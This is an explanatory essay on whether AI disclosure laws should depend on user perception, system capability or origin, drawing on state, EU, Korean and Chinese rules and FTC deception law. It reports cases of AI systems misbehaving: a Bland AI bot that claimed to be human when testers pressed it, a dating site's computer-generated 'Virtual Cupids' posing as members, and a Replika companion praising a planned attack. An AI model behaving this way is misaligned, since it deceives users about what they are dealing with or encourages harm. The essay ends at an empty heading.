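# Should AI disclosure rules depend on user perception or system capability?

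## Disclosure rules and the two triggers

An AI disclosure rule is a law that requires whoever runs an automated system to let people know they are dealing with a machine. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and China's rule for companion services in July. The European Union's has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with a user over time. All twelve laws require some disclosure.

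Disclosure laws differ on which AI systems they cover. In Maine, disclosure depends on whether a consumer might mistake the system for a human being. In South Korea, a company must give advance notice if its product uses generative AI (systems that produce new text, speech or images from patterns learned in training), whatever its customers believe. Many recent laws combine the two approaches, so a company may have to disclose the same chatbot in one place but not in another.

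The disagreement matters more than it did when California passed its bot law in 2018, because machines have become harder to recognise. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 UK adults, and 62.6% reported having been unsure at some point whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The figure does not measure how often people guessed wrong. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) attribute the uncertainty to four changes. Synthetic text and speech have lost the flaws that made them recognisable, more conversations happen by voice, more people use AI for role-play, and companies now use AI on phone lines and messaging services where people expect a person.

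### Three kinds of rule

Legislators have written three kinds of rule that are easy to confuse. A disclosure duty requires the operator to tell people, unasked, that they are dealing with a machine. An on-request duty requires the system to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is a machine. A ban on claiming to be human forbids the system to state or imply that it is a person. A 2025 California bill contained all three. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* analysis, the bill required a bot to identify itself before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked whether it was a bot, and not try to mislead anyone about this.

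A system can comply with one of these rules and break another. Suppose a customer asks a support bot whether it is a person, and the bot replies that it is happy to help with the order. *RealityTest* grades such replies as ambiguous, separately from outright claims to be human. The reply breaches a duty to disclose on request but probably not a ban on claiming to be human. A bot that introduces itself as Dave, an employee of six years, breaches the ban even if nobody has asked it anything. A companion chatbot can also display a correct notice at the start of a conversation and insist an hour later that it is a woman living in Leeds. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to give the notice and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from contradicting it.

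The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires disclosure on request, but only if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" and the system is generative AI as the statute defines it. So a Utah customer who asks a scripted bot whether it is human has no right under this chapter to a true answer, though general consumer law might still prohibit a lie. A supplier also avoids enforcement if its system discloses clearly at the outset and throughout.

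The dispute over triggers mostly concerns the duty to disclose without being asked, because the law must decide in advance who gets a notice. This is less of a problem when someone asks, since she has already raised the doubt.

### Perception, capability and origin

A trigger is the condition that must hold before a duty to disclose applies. Three one-sentence laws, all invented, show the main options:

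- Perception trigger: "A business must tell a person that no human is taking part if a reasonable person could otherwise believe that one is."
- Capability trigger: "A business must tell a person whenever generative AI composes the replies."
- Origin trigger: "A business must tell a person whenever nobody is writing or choosing the replies."

To apply the perception clause, a business has to consider its audience and how it presents the software, including the name, photograph, voice and channel. The same software may need a notice on one website but not on another. To apply the capability clause, the business has to know how the system works, which an engineer can usually explain. The origin clause depends only on whether a person is behind the messages, not on the audience or the system's sophistication.

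AB 410 changed from one type of trigger to another in committee. As introduced, the bill defined a bot as an automated account whose posts were substantially not the result of a human being, or were the result of generative AI, which is close to a pure origin trigger. The committee's amendments added the condition that a reasonable person communicating with the bot "could believe" it to be human, to exclude cartoon characters in video games and other bots that are obviously not people.

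Perception triggers differ in whose belief counts. One version depends on what the actual user believes, and requires a notice if that user thinks the AI is human. It protects exactly the people who are mistaken, but the operator cannot know who they are when a conversation begins, so it seems to work better as a supplement during the conversation. The European Commission (2026) uses it this way in its guidelines on the EU rule, for users whose messages suggest that they are confused.

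The usual perception trigger is the reasonable-person test, which depends on what an ordinary sensible person would believe rather than what the particular user believed. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) is a nearly pure example because nothing in its test depends on how the technology works. It applies to a chatbot "or any other computer technology" that a business uses in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human being. A business can apply this test before it has any customers, but the test misses customers who are easier to fool than the ordinary one.

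An obviousness exception also depends on user perception, but it makes disclosure the default. Under the EU rule, for example, the operator may omit the notice only where it is obvious to an average member of the audience that they are interacting with AI. Doubtful cases therefore require disclosure, whereas under a clause like Maine's the operator may presumably stay silent until someone shows that customers could be misled.

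The last version depends on whether the operator intends to mislead, as California's 2018 law does. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Californian test requires an intent to mislead for a particular purpose and result, and that these facts may often be hard to prove. The test would not cover an operator who gives a bot a human name out of habit, even if the bot fools thousands of people.

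Capability triggers also vary, and some depend on technical design. Utah's definition covers a system that is trained on data, simulates human conversation and "generates non-scripted outputs" with limited or no human oversight. South Korea's law also uses this kind of trigger. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it requires advance notice for any product that uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, and a line in the terms of service can be enough to give that notice.

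Other disclosure rules depend on function, meaning what the system does for the person using it. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's measures cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. The wording of a function trigger can greatly change which systems it covers. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds that the companion laws in California, Connecticut and Washington cover systems *able* to sustain a relationship, while those in Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island cover systems *designed* to simulate one. Eichen and Leong expect the "able" wording to cover many general-purpose chatbots that were not sold as companions.

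A trigger could also depend on scale, such as the number of users, but legislators seem to use scale only for heavier obligations. In China, a provider with one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must carry out a safety assessment, while services of any size must tell users that they are talking to AI.

Most statutes use two triggers in sequence. A capability definition determines which systems the law covers, and a perception test then determines whether a covered system needs a notice. Eichen and Leong report that most of the twelve state laws work this way, requiring a notice only where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington omit the perception test and require the notice regardless.

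### Mistaken identity and mind attribution

The phrase "thinking the bot is human" can mean two things. A person may believe they are talking to a human, which is a factual mistake that a true statement can in principle correct. Or a person may know they are talking to a machine and still treat it as having feelings, intentions or consciousness. This is mind attribution, and a notice that reads "you are talking to an AI" gives such a person no new information.

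Mind attribution is a loose category. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically investigated which mental states lie behind statements that a chatbot is conscious. Some people may mean that it can suffer, and others only that it has some kind of experience, which need not be pleasant or unpleasant, like seeing a white wall. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the practical concern that people act on an AI system's suggestions and weigh them much as they would a human adviser's.

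Design can encourage either response. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) distinguishes a humanlike appearance, such as a robot's human face, from a claim to agency or selfhood, such as a chatbot's use of "I think". A disclosure notice directly contradicts the face but does much less to counter "I think", since a user can accept that she is talking to a machine and still conclude that it thinks. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which synthetic speech gave listeners a stronger sense of personhood than text did, even when they knew that the speaker was artificial.

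The evidence on confusion mostly concerns mistaken identity. *RealityTest* combined its survey with Reddit discussions and sorted 356 reports of uncertainty into three scenarios. Service automation, where a company's AI helps customers without announcing itself, accounted for 302. Adversarial deception, such as romance fraud and financial scams, accounted for 47. Only 7 came from consensual immersion, where people knowingly talk to an AI companion or therapist and their awareness may fade. These figures don't measure prevalence, because the researchers sought out high-stakes Reddit threads. More importantly, a study that collects reports of uncertainty leaves out people who were never uncertain, such as someone who has known from the first day that her companion is software but would grieve if the company shut it down.

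A perception trigger addresses users who mistake a chatbot for a human, so it doesn't apply to someone who knows the chatbot is artificial but depends on it emotionally. A capability trigger based on function can cover her. Washington's legislature clearly had people like her in mind, since it cited emotional dependency and chatbots that imitate "empathy, affection, or intimacy" in its findings. Whether reminding her that the chatbot is artificial does her any good is a separate, empirical question.

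### Six cases

Six cases, all invented, show where the triggers give different answers:

1. Anna, a shop's help window with a woman's photograph, offers buttons to click and returns fixed answers.
2. A support bot scans what customers type for keywords and replies from a script, much as the 1960s program ELIZA did.
3. A voice agent built on a language model phones a dentist's surgery to book an appointment for its owner.
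4. A code assistant, available only to professional developers, suggests and reviews software.
5. A companion chatbot carries a clear AI label. Its user knows that it is a machine and is attached to it.
6. An AI system drafts an email, and an employee reads it and sends it under her own name.

The table applies the three invented clauses to them, with a further column for a function trigger limited to systems that sustain a relationship.

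| Case | Perception | Capability: generative AI | Capability: sustains a relationship | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna | Probably | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Keyword bot | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Call to the dentist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Code assistant | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Labelled companion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Reviewed email | No | Yes | No | No |

Anna is the simplest of the six systems but, because of the photograph, may fool more people than the code assistant, which is a problem for anyone who favours a capability trigger. Even the origin answer is open to dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in the debate over AB 410 that a program with pre-written answers delivers the speech of the people who wrote them.

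The call to the dentist meets three of the four conditions, but it shows that a law must also specify whom it protects. Maine's statute protects a "consumer", and the receptionist who answers the phone is not one. A duty owed to the system's "users" might not cover her either, because the user is the patient who had the agent call.

The perception and capability triggers lead to opposite results for the code assistant, though hardly anyone is at risk either way. The European Commission lists such tools as examples of obvious AI, which need no notice, while South Korea's rule would require one. The triggers also lead to opposite results for the labelled companion, but much more is at stake because the user's attachment does not depend on a false belief about what she is talking to.

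The reviewed email raises the question of how much human involvement cancels the duty to disclose. Utah's definition would probably exclude it because a person oversees the output. The European Commission also exempts text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but not text that a person merely could have reviewed. An employee who approves three hundred drafts an hour without opening them falls between these cases, and a court would have to determine how much she reviewed them.

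## The case for a perception trigger

Defenders of a perception trigger argue that the wrong to be prevented is a false belief that affects a decision. For example, a customer using a support chat might take the bot for a person and then rely on its promise of a refund or describe an illness, which she would not have done had she known it was software. A customer who already knows this loses nothing if the business leaves out a notice, because he would learn nothing from it. If a notice can only correct a false belief, the duty to give one should arise only where that belief is likely.

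The argument is only about notices. Someone can doubt that telling people what they already know will achieve much and still want age limits or privacy rules for chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the narrowed AB 410 on similar grounds. It saw a strong case for telling people what they are talking to wherever they "might reasonably mistake the bot for another human". Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a template from a US consumer group, covers conversational technology that may lead a reasonable person to make this mistake, even if no customer ever does. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.243* has nearly the same wording.

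### Roots in consumer law

The test is much older than chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, summarised its case law in a 1983 letter to Congress. Under the FTC (1983) standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the practice fooled anyone or was intended to deceive. According to the law review article *Deception by Design*, most state deception claims do not require proof of intent either. California's 2018 bot law does require it, which makes the law harder to enforce.

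The argument depends heavily on materiality. The FTC does not judge whether consumers' preferences are sensible. If customers would rather deal with a person, a company cannot defend its undisclosed bot by showing that the bot's answers are just as good. But a false belief that changes nobody's conduct does not make a practice legally deceptive, however many people hold it.

Most undisclosed bots never claim to be human. The business just says nothing, and the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers. In two older cases, its decision depended on what buyers assumed. The Commission found that a dealer misled buyers by selling late-model used cars without revealing their earlier use, because some buyers would assume that nobody had used the car in a way that reduced its value. It dismissed a complaint against a company that sold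 unmarked craft goods in Alaska, because FTC lawyers had alleged but not shown that buyers would think Alaska natives had made the goods by hand. An unlabelled chat window could resemble either case, depending on whether people assume that a human is replying.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses a similar test. It judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The AI Act's exception for obvious cases describes its reasonable person in almost the same words. Under the directive, if a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group.

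### Neutrality and economy

A perception trigger does not go out of date when the technology changes, because it depends on the user's impression and not on how the system works. The FTC (2014) settled with JDI Dating, an English company that ran 18 dating websites. People who set up a free profile soon received messages that seemed to come from interested members nearby, and had to pay $10 to $30 a month to reply. Almost all the messages came from "Virtual Cupids", profiles that the company had generated by computer. The only sign was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which users were unlikely to notice or understand. JDI paid $616,165, and the settlement requires it to tell people clearly about virtual profiles.

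This happened well before modern generative AI, and a capability definition like Utah's, which covers only unscripted output, might well have missed the Cupids. The FTC later brought a similar complaint against NGL, an anonymous-messaging app that in 2022 began sending users computer-generated messages that appeared to be from real people. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on AI systems whose makers secretly steer the systems' answers. The proposal still rests on the 1983 test, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy*.

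The argument from false belief also covers users who mistake a person for a machine. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) discusses "Wizard-of-Oz" setups, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems autonomous. He asks whether gathering information this way resembles pretexting, where someone obtains private data by posing as someone else. A user who confides in such a robot because she thinks no human is listening is acting on a false belief. Capability and origin triggers do not protect her, since a person wrote the replies.

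A perception trigger also avoids unnecessary burdens. Oakland Privacy, which opposed AB 410, described a bot that one of its members built to post on Twitter whenever a local council or board in the San Francisco Bay Area put surveillance technology on its agenda. The member never hid that it was a bot. A duty covering every bot would burden hobbyists like this member, along with the makers of video games, appliances and professional software, and protect hardly anyone.

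The savings are smaller for a company that runs an ordinary support chat. It must either find out how customers perceive the bot or add a line of disclosure, which is cheaper. DLA Piper advises advertisers to err on the side of transparency for now. So the savings argument seems strongest for products that nobody would mistake for a person, and fairly weak for borderline cases.

### Whose perception counts

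A test built on the reasonable consumer seems to leave out the people whom bots fool most easily. The earlier American standard protected them more. The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes a court that read the law as protecting a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Before 1983, showing a capacity to deceive was enough. Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 letter that changed this standard, and critics complained that deception would become harder to prove.

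Defenders can point to two adjustments in the newer standard. When a business targets a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. And a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive, so a company cannot excuse a bot by showing that most customers realized it was one. The FTC does ignore eccentric mistakes. For example, it says a baker need not explain that Danish pastry isn't made in Denmark.

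These adjustments work well for a talking toy or a phone service for pensioners. The California committee noted that older adults may not know that AI bots exist, let alone that they can replicate voices, and a business that serves mainly older people would have to allow for that. The adjustments work much less well for a general-purpose assistant or a supermarket's help line, which children and people with dementia use alongside everyone else. The business does not target either group, and someone with dementia may not count towards a minority of *reasonable* consumers. A legislature could restore the older standard for bots, but almost every service has some credulous users, so notices would be required nearly everywhere and the economy argument would largely disappear.

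### A standard that moves with the public

The FTC treats the public's familiarity with a product as one factor in how consumers will react. DLA Piper reads the federal standard as applying to a chatbot only if its presence is unexpected and material. So the duty to disclose chatbots shrinks as people come to expect them.

Companies could speed up changes in what consumers expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports that, under the July 2026 proposal, firms can shape consumer expectations by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing that their systems put certain objectives ahead of what users request. The proposal concerns steering, but by the same logic a bank could announce for a year that machines answer its phones and then argue that no caller expects a person.

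Defenders will say this is the right result, because nobody needs a warning that a recorded cinema timetable is a recording, and a duty that lapses once people stop making the mistake has done its job. That seems right where people become confident that they are dealing with a machine. It is much less convincing where they only become unsure, as most adults in the *RealityTest* survey had been at some point. Silence does not mislead an unsure customer, since she does not believe she is talking to a human, but she still lacks information she may want before deciding what to say.

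Consumer law has dealt with this kind of ignorance on grounds other than deception. The FTC requires sellers of home insulation to test it by a set method and disclose the result in advertising. It justified the general duty on grounds of unfairness, because buyers had no standard measure and could not reasonably avoid a bad purchase. A similar argument would support notices for people who cannot tell who is answering them, but it differs from the argument about false belief and points towards a broader trigger.

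How far the standard drifts depends on its wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 people who use a support chat assume a person is answering, 30 cannot tell and 10 are sure it is a machine. Some years later, 10 assume it is a person, 50 cannot tell and 40 are sure it is a machine. A rule that applies where an ordinary person *would* believe they are talking to a human covered the chat at first but no longer does. The significant-minority rule might still apply, though a company would dispute whether 10 in 100 is enough. A rule like the amended AB 410, which covers bots that a reasonable person *could* believe to be human, probably still applies. So does a rule with an obviousness exception, since the answer is not obvious to 60 people in 100.

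Disclosure also changes what people expect. The committee thought that operators who comply would teach consumers how common bots are, which should make people more wary. But if nearly every bot carries a label, people may more readily take an unlabelled one for a person. A perception trigger would then remain relevant, because the duty to disclose would help create the assumption it depends on.

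### What an operator can know in advance

A business cannot observe its customers' beliefs directly, a problem advertisers have had for decades. The FTC accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony and surveys as evidence of what consumers understood, along with copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and find out what they took from it. A bot's operator could run a similar test by putting 200 people from the expected audience through a session without mentioning AI, then asking who they thought was answering. If 30 say a person, the operator knows that the bot misleads about 15% of its audience and has to decide whether that is a significant minority.

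The result may not hold, because the same bot may fool more people by voice than by text, and a generative system's replies vary between users and between versions of the model. The California committee recounts a 2024 test by the magazine *WIRED* of a customer service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human. An operator who had tested only the intended behaviour would have missed this.

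Many operators can avoid having to predict what users will perceive by making the AI obvious. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own chatbot against the EU rule. The feature's name alluded to a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon appeared beside the name, and an opening message warned that AI can make mistakes. The compliance work consisted of documenting these cues. Difficult predictions about perception therefore fall mainly on operators who don't want to tell users about the AI, and defenders of a perception trigger can fairly reply that those operators should bear the burden.

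The reply is less useful to regulators, who need evidence about beliefs to act against a silent operator. The Alaskan craft case failed because it lacked that evidence. Even a general policy draws this criticism. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC's July proposal attributes expectations to consumers without naming one who was deceived.

### People who already know

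The claim that a notice does nothing for people who hold no false belief is the easiest part of the argument to misuse, because it can be taken to mean that these people need no protection.

ELLEgirlBuddy was an early instant-messaging bot that posed as a teenager to draw girls to a magazine's website. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) recounts that few people mistook it for a real person, but many chatted with it at length, and the company could analyse the transcripts for insights about its market. A perception trigger would have required no notice, and a notice that ELLEgirlBuddy was a bot would have told most of the girls nothing new. But they may not have known what the company did with their conversations. A defender of the trigger can answer that this was also a false belief, about privacy rather than the bot's identity, and that ordinary deception law can require a different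 notice to correct it.

Bots can harm people without deceiving them. Lamo and Calo point out that bots can inflate a politician's following or flood a hashtag with abuse, even after being unmasked. They want regulators to identify the specific harm in each context before restricting bots. This criticism applies at least as much to capability triggers, because requiring more bots to carry a notice does not make the notice a better remedy for a flooded hashtag.

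Attachment is a harder case for the defenders. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a user can form a close relationship with a therapeutic chatbot while knowing it is not human, and that transparency rules may even deepen users' trust in a system. If so, the defenders are right that a notice does not help her, but she may well need some other kind of help.

American consumer law, too, covers more than false beliefs. The FTC can act against unfair practices, and NYU's *The Luring Test*, a post by an FTC attorney, argues that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. Hartzog suggests that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency with power over "abusive" conduct, might in some contexts be better equipped than the FTC to act against companies that exploit people's emotional bonds with robots.

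The content of the notice probably matters too. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card and a repeated banner stating that they were chatting with an AI. Others saw a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which reduced persuasion. Users who know they are talking to an AI may still not know what its owner wants from them.

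### The six cases under the test

The code assistant is the easiest of the six cases. Professional developers know they are using AI, so nobody holds a false belief and the operator does not have to notify them.

The labelled companion also needs no further notice as long as its user knows what it is, but that could change during the conversation. The FTC considers the whole course of dealing, and an accurate disclosure in small print may not correct a false impression. A companion that keeps insisting it is a real woman could therefore mislead someone despite its label.

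In the call to the dentist, the receptionist very likely holds a false belief, but it is uncertain whether the rest of the deception standard is met. Google's Duplex, released in 2018, made calls like this with "ums" and pauses, and Lamo and Calo thought a receptionist was unlikely to realise that the caller was a machine. If she would have hung up on a machine, her belief affected what she did, whether or not hanging up makes sense. But the deception standard protects consumers, and she is at work. It is also unclear who would owe her the notice. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer-protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous agents, but this agent is acting for a patient, not a company.

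Anna, the help window with buttons and fixed answers, is a borderline case. The name and photograph suggest a person, and Perkins Coie, a law firm, warns that the legal risk is especially acute where a business took steps to make users believe they were dealing with a human. But the buttons suggest a machine, and only a test on users would show which impression is stronger. Even if many customers think a woman is choosing the answers, someone who wants to know the opening hours would probably act the same either way. Anna might then need a notice under a clause that depends on belief alone, but not under the FTC standard, which also requires the belief to be material.

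The keyword bot may pass for a person for two or three exchanges before it repeats itself, especially in a chat window where staff also answer, because customers there are more likely to expect a person. If a customer has already described her medical history, it does her little good to realize a minute later that she was talking to a bot. The FTC holds that a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before she buys.

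Under a clause that requires notice only when no human is taking part, an AI-drafted email that a person reviewed is exempt. That exemption is harder to accept if the email is a letter of condolence, because the recipient may believe that the sender chose the words and may care a great deal that the sender did not. The argument from false belief supports notifying this recipient as much as the customer in the support window, but the clause does not require it.

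## The case for a capability trigger and for universal disclosure

A perception trigger requires a business to predict what users will believe about its product. Supporters of a capability trigger want the duty to disclose to depend on facts the business can establish before launch, such as whether a chatbot generates its own replies, remembers its users or runs without anyone checking it. These facts do not vary with the audience.

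Rules of this kind, like the deception standard, are older than chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites one in its analysis of AB 410. A company that uses an automatic dialling machine must first have a live person identify the business, explain the call, ask for consent, and say if the recorded message uses an artificial voice. The duty applies even if anyone would recognise the voice as a recording. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) compares bot notices to the warning that many places require before someone records a phone call, which is also required whatever the other party suspects.

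### What an operator knows before launch

Suppose a software firm sells the same generative support bot to 400 shops, and each shop gives it a name, a picture and a tone. Under a perception trigger, every shop has to judge whether its own customers might take the bot for a person. Under a capability trigger, one judgment covers all 400 shops, and it still holds if an update makes the bot sound more human. The firm can therefore build the notice into the product. The California committee thought this relatively simple to program, since the notice can appear in the first message or a banner before the user types anything. Unlike a truthful answer to a later question, a fixed notice does not depend on how the model behaves.

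Regulators also have less to prove, because an inspector can open an account and see whether the notice appears, without surveying users. New York's law on AI companions sets a schedule that an inspector can check with a clock. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues.

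This only works if the inspector knows who runs the system. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* quotes Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), who warned that governments are badly placed to tell which social media accounts are bots. To do so, they would need to know where, when and how people made every post, which would end anonymous speech online. EFF adds that some accounts are "centaurs", run by a person and a program together. Platforms can guess from keystroke timing or mouse movements, but may mislabel people who dictate their posts because of a disability. So a regulator can easily check a bank's declared chatbot but would struggle to check an anonymous account. A perception trigger has the same problem, since the regulator would still have to show that the account was a bot.

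The argument from certainty seems strongest for agents that will deal with people their makers know nothing about. An assistant that phones businesses for its owner might reach a receptionist, a teenager helping out in the shop or another company's software. Its maker cannot test it on all of them but can have it open every call with the same disclosure. Walsh wants the duty to cover conversations between machines too. He argues that if you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, you want it to be told whether it is dealing with a person or with the dealer's bot. A test of what a reasonable person would believe gives no clear answer when the listener is a machine.

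### Harm without a false belief

Some systems may harm people who know they are talking to a machine. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes this argument in a *New York Times* essay reproduced in *Yuval Noah Harari asks* (Picciano, 2024). Harari worries that chatbots will form intimate relationships with millions of people and use those relationships to sell products or win votes. He gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, went public and lost his job. Lemoine worked on LaMDA, so he knew it was software.

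Harari's other example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a companion on the app Replika, which had called his plan "very wise". Harari concedes that Chail apparently had mental difficulties before he started using the chatbot and that the plan was his own idea. The case is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the attack, but it does show that a companion system could praise such a plan to a man who was attached to it.

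These cases support making some legal duty depend on capability, but they give much weaker support for making a disclosure duty depend on it. Harari proposes that AI systems identify themselves, which would have told Lemoine nothing he didn't already know. Tobey and colleagues report that all twelve state companion laws also require operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. A capability definition is a sensible way to decide which companies need such a protocol, because the risk comes from long emotional conversations, whatever the user believes. Unless reminders help users who have become attached, the case for using the same definition to decide who needs a notice has to rest mainly on certainty.

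### Design, function and foreseeable behaviour

Capability triggers vary in how much of that certainty they preserve. A trigger based on technical design, like Utah's, preserves the most, but engineers can still build systems that are hard to classify. For example, a support bot might use a trained model to choose among 5,000 answers written by staff. Utah's definition covers only unscripted output, so it probably excludes this bot. If the company then lets the model reword each answer to match the customer's tone, the definition probably covers the bot, although customers may not notice any difference.

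Utah's legislature added a condition for high-stakes conversations, since a system's technical design reveals little about what is at stake. Its chapter on generative AI requires people in licensed occupations to disclose the AI, without being asked, in "high-risk" interactions. These include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision. They must give the notice at the start of a spoken interaction or before a written one. The duty applies whether or not the patient or client thinks a human is replying, so a therapist must disclose a chatbot even to clients who already know about it.

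New York uses a function trigger. According to Counsel Stack, the state defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. This is close to the harm that Harari describes. On a plain reading, a system must do all three, so a company might escape the definition by switching off the unprompted questions, even if its users stayed as attached as before. Tobey and colleagues find broader wording in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". That wording is much harder to evade, but without the exceptions for business and other narrow uses it would cover nearly every chatbot.

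The remaining version depends on what harm the operator can foresee. Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer a minor a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* lists encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating among them. This trigger loses most of the certainty, because the operator has to predict what a model might do over thousands of conversations. The operator can test the model more easily than it can test the public, but finding no harmful replies in testing does not prove that one was unforeseeable.

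Foreseeable harm also seems a poor basis for requiring a notice. If a company can foresee that its product may encourage a child to starve herself, telling her that the product is AI is not an adequate response. Connecticut's legislature apparently agreed. According to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), the state's disclosure duty uses a perception test, covering AI companions that people could reasonably mistake for humans.

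### Every machine discloses

An origin trigger avoids these boundary problems because it doesn't depend on what the system can do. Walsh's proposal comes closest to it. He named it after the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh admits that the Act restricted cars more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he thinks the public had a right to a warning until society had adjusted to the new machines.

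Walsh's "Turing Red Flag law" would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The design rule is about perception, but the notice rule applies whatever the user believes, and Walsh's best examples for it involve people who hold no false belief. A driver who knows that the car ahead in the fog is autonomous can assume that its radar shows a clear road, and need not leave extra room in case it brakes suddenly. A poker player would like to know whether an opponent is software that never tires and computes the odds accurately. Both want to know what they are dealing with so they can predict what it will do. The argument also covers the customer who cannot tell who is answering her, and a deception standard does not.

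Harari gives a political version of this argument. In a 2023 essay that Bownds (2023) excerpts, he called for mandatory disclosure as the first AI regulation, because a conversation in which he cannot tell a human from an AI is "the end of democracy". In his later essay, he argues that someone who debates abortion or climate policy with a bot posing as a human wastes her time, since the bot cannot be persuaded, and that everything she tells it helps it refine its arguments.

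The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared such systems to counterfeit money. In an essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for laws against creating "counterfeit people" or passing them along. He wanted a watermark like the one on banknotes, with phones and computers built to detect it and warn their users. Anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties". Harari has made the same comparison, and Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots*, reports that he suggested 20-year prison terms for tech executives. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, renews Dennett's call and would also bar chatbots from using the first person.

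Advocates of universal disclosure often cite Dennett and Harari, whose main objections are narrower. Dennett objects to counterfeits that "can pass for real", and Harari wants to ban bots that pretend to be human. Neither gives much reason to label a program that posts council agendas. Their arguments support a ban on bots claiming to be human, or a perception-based disclosure rule with severe penalties, at least as well as they support universal disclosure.

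Dennett thought that people tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that this tendency is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Counterfeit digital persons*). If he was right, a notice at the start of a conversation may have little effect on the user ten minutes later. A law would then have to change how the systems talk, as Marcus's rule about the first person would.

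Schliesser doubts the analogy to counterfeit money. In his view, counterfeiting mostly hurt sovereigns, who needed to control the currency in which they collected taxes, and penalties for it fell once power passed to parliaments. He takes the risk from humanlike systems seriously, but he worries that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance society to keep people from trusting the wrong machine.

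Walsh defends the widest disclosure duty, but his law would still depend on a definition of "autonomous" systems, which he provisionally describes as having some freedom to act independently. He is unsure about computer-generated text, such as the corporate earnings reports that the Associated Press was already automating in 2015. He suggests that readers might not care whether a computer drew up a weather map but might want to know if one wrote the match report. *Human, or human-like?*, an essay published by the OECD, would extend the principle to static content in general, so that people can find out whether a human or a machine made it.

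### The free-speech dispute

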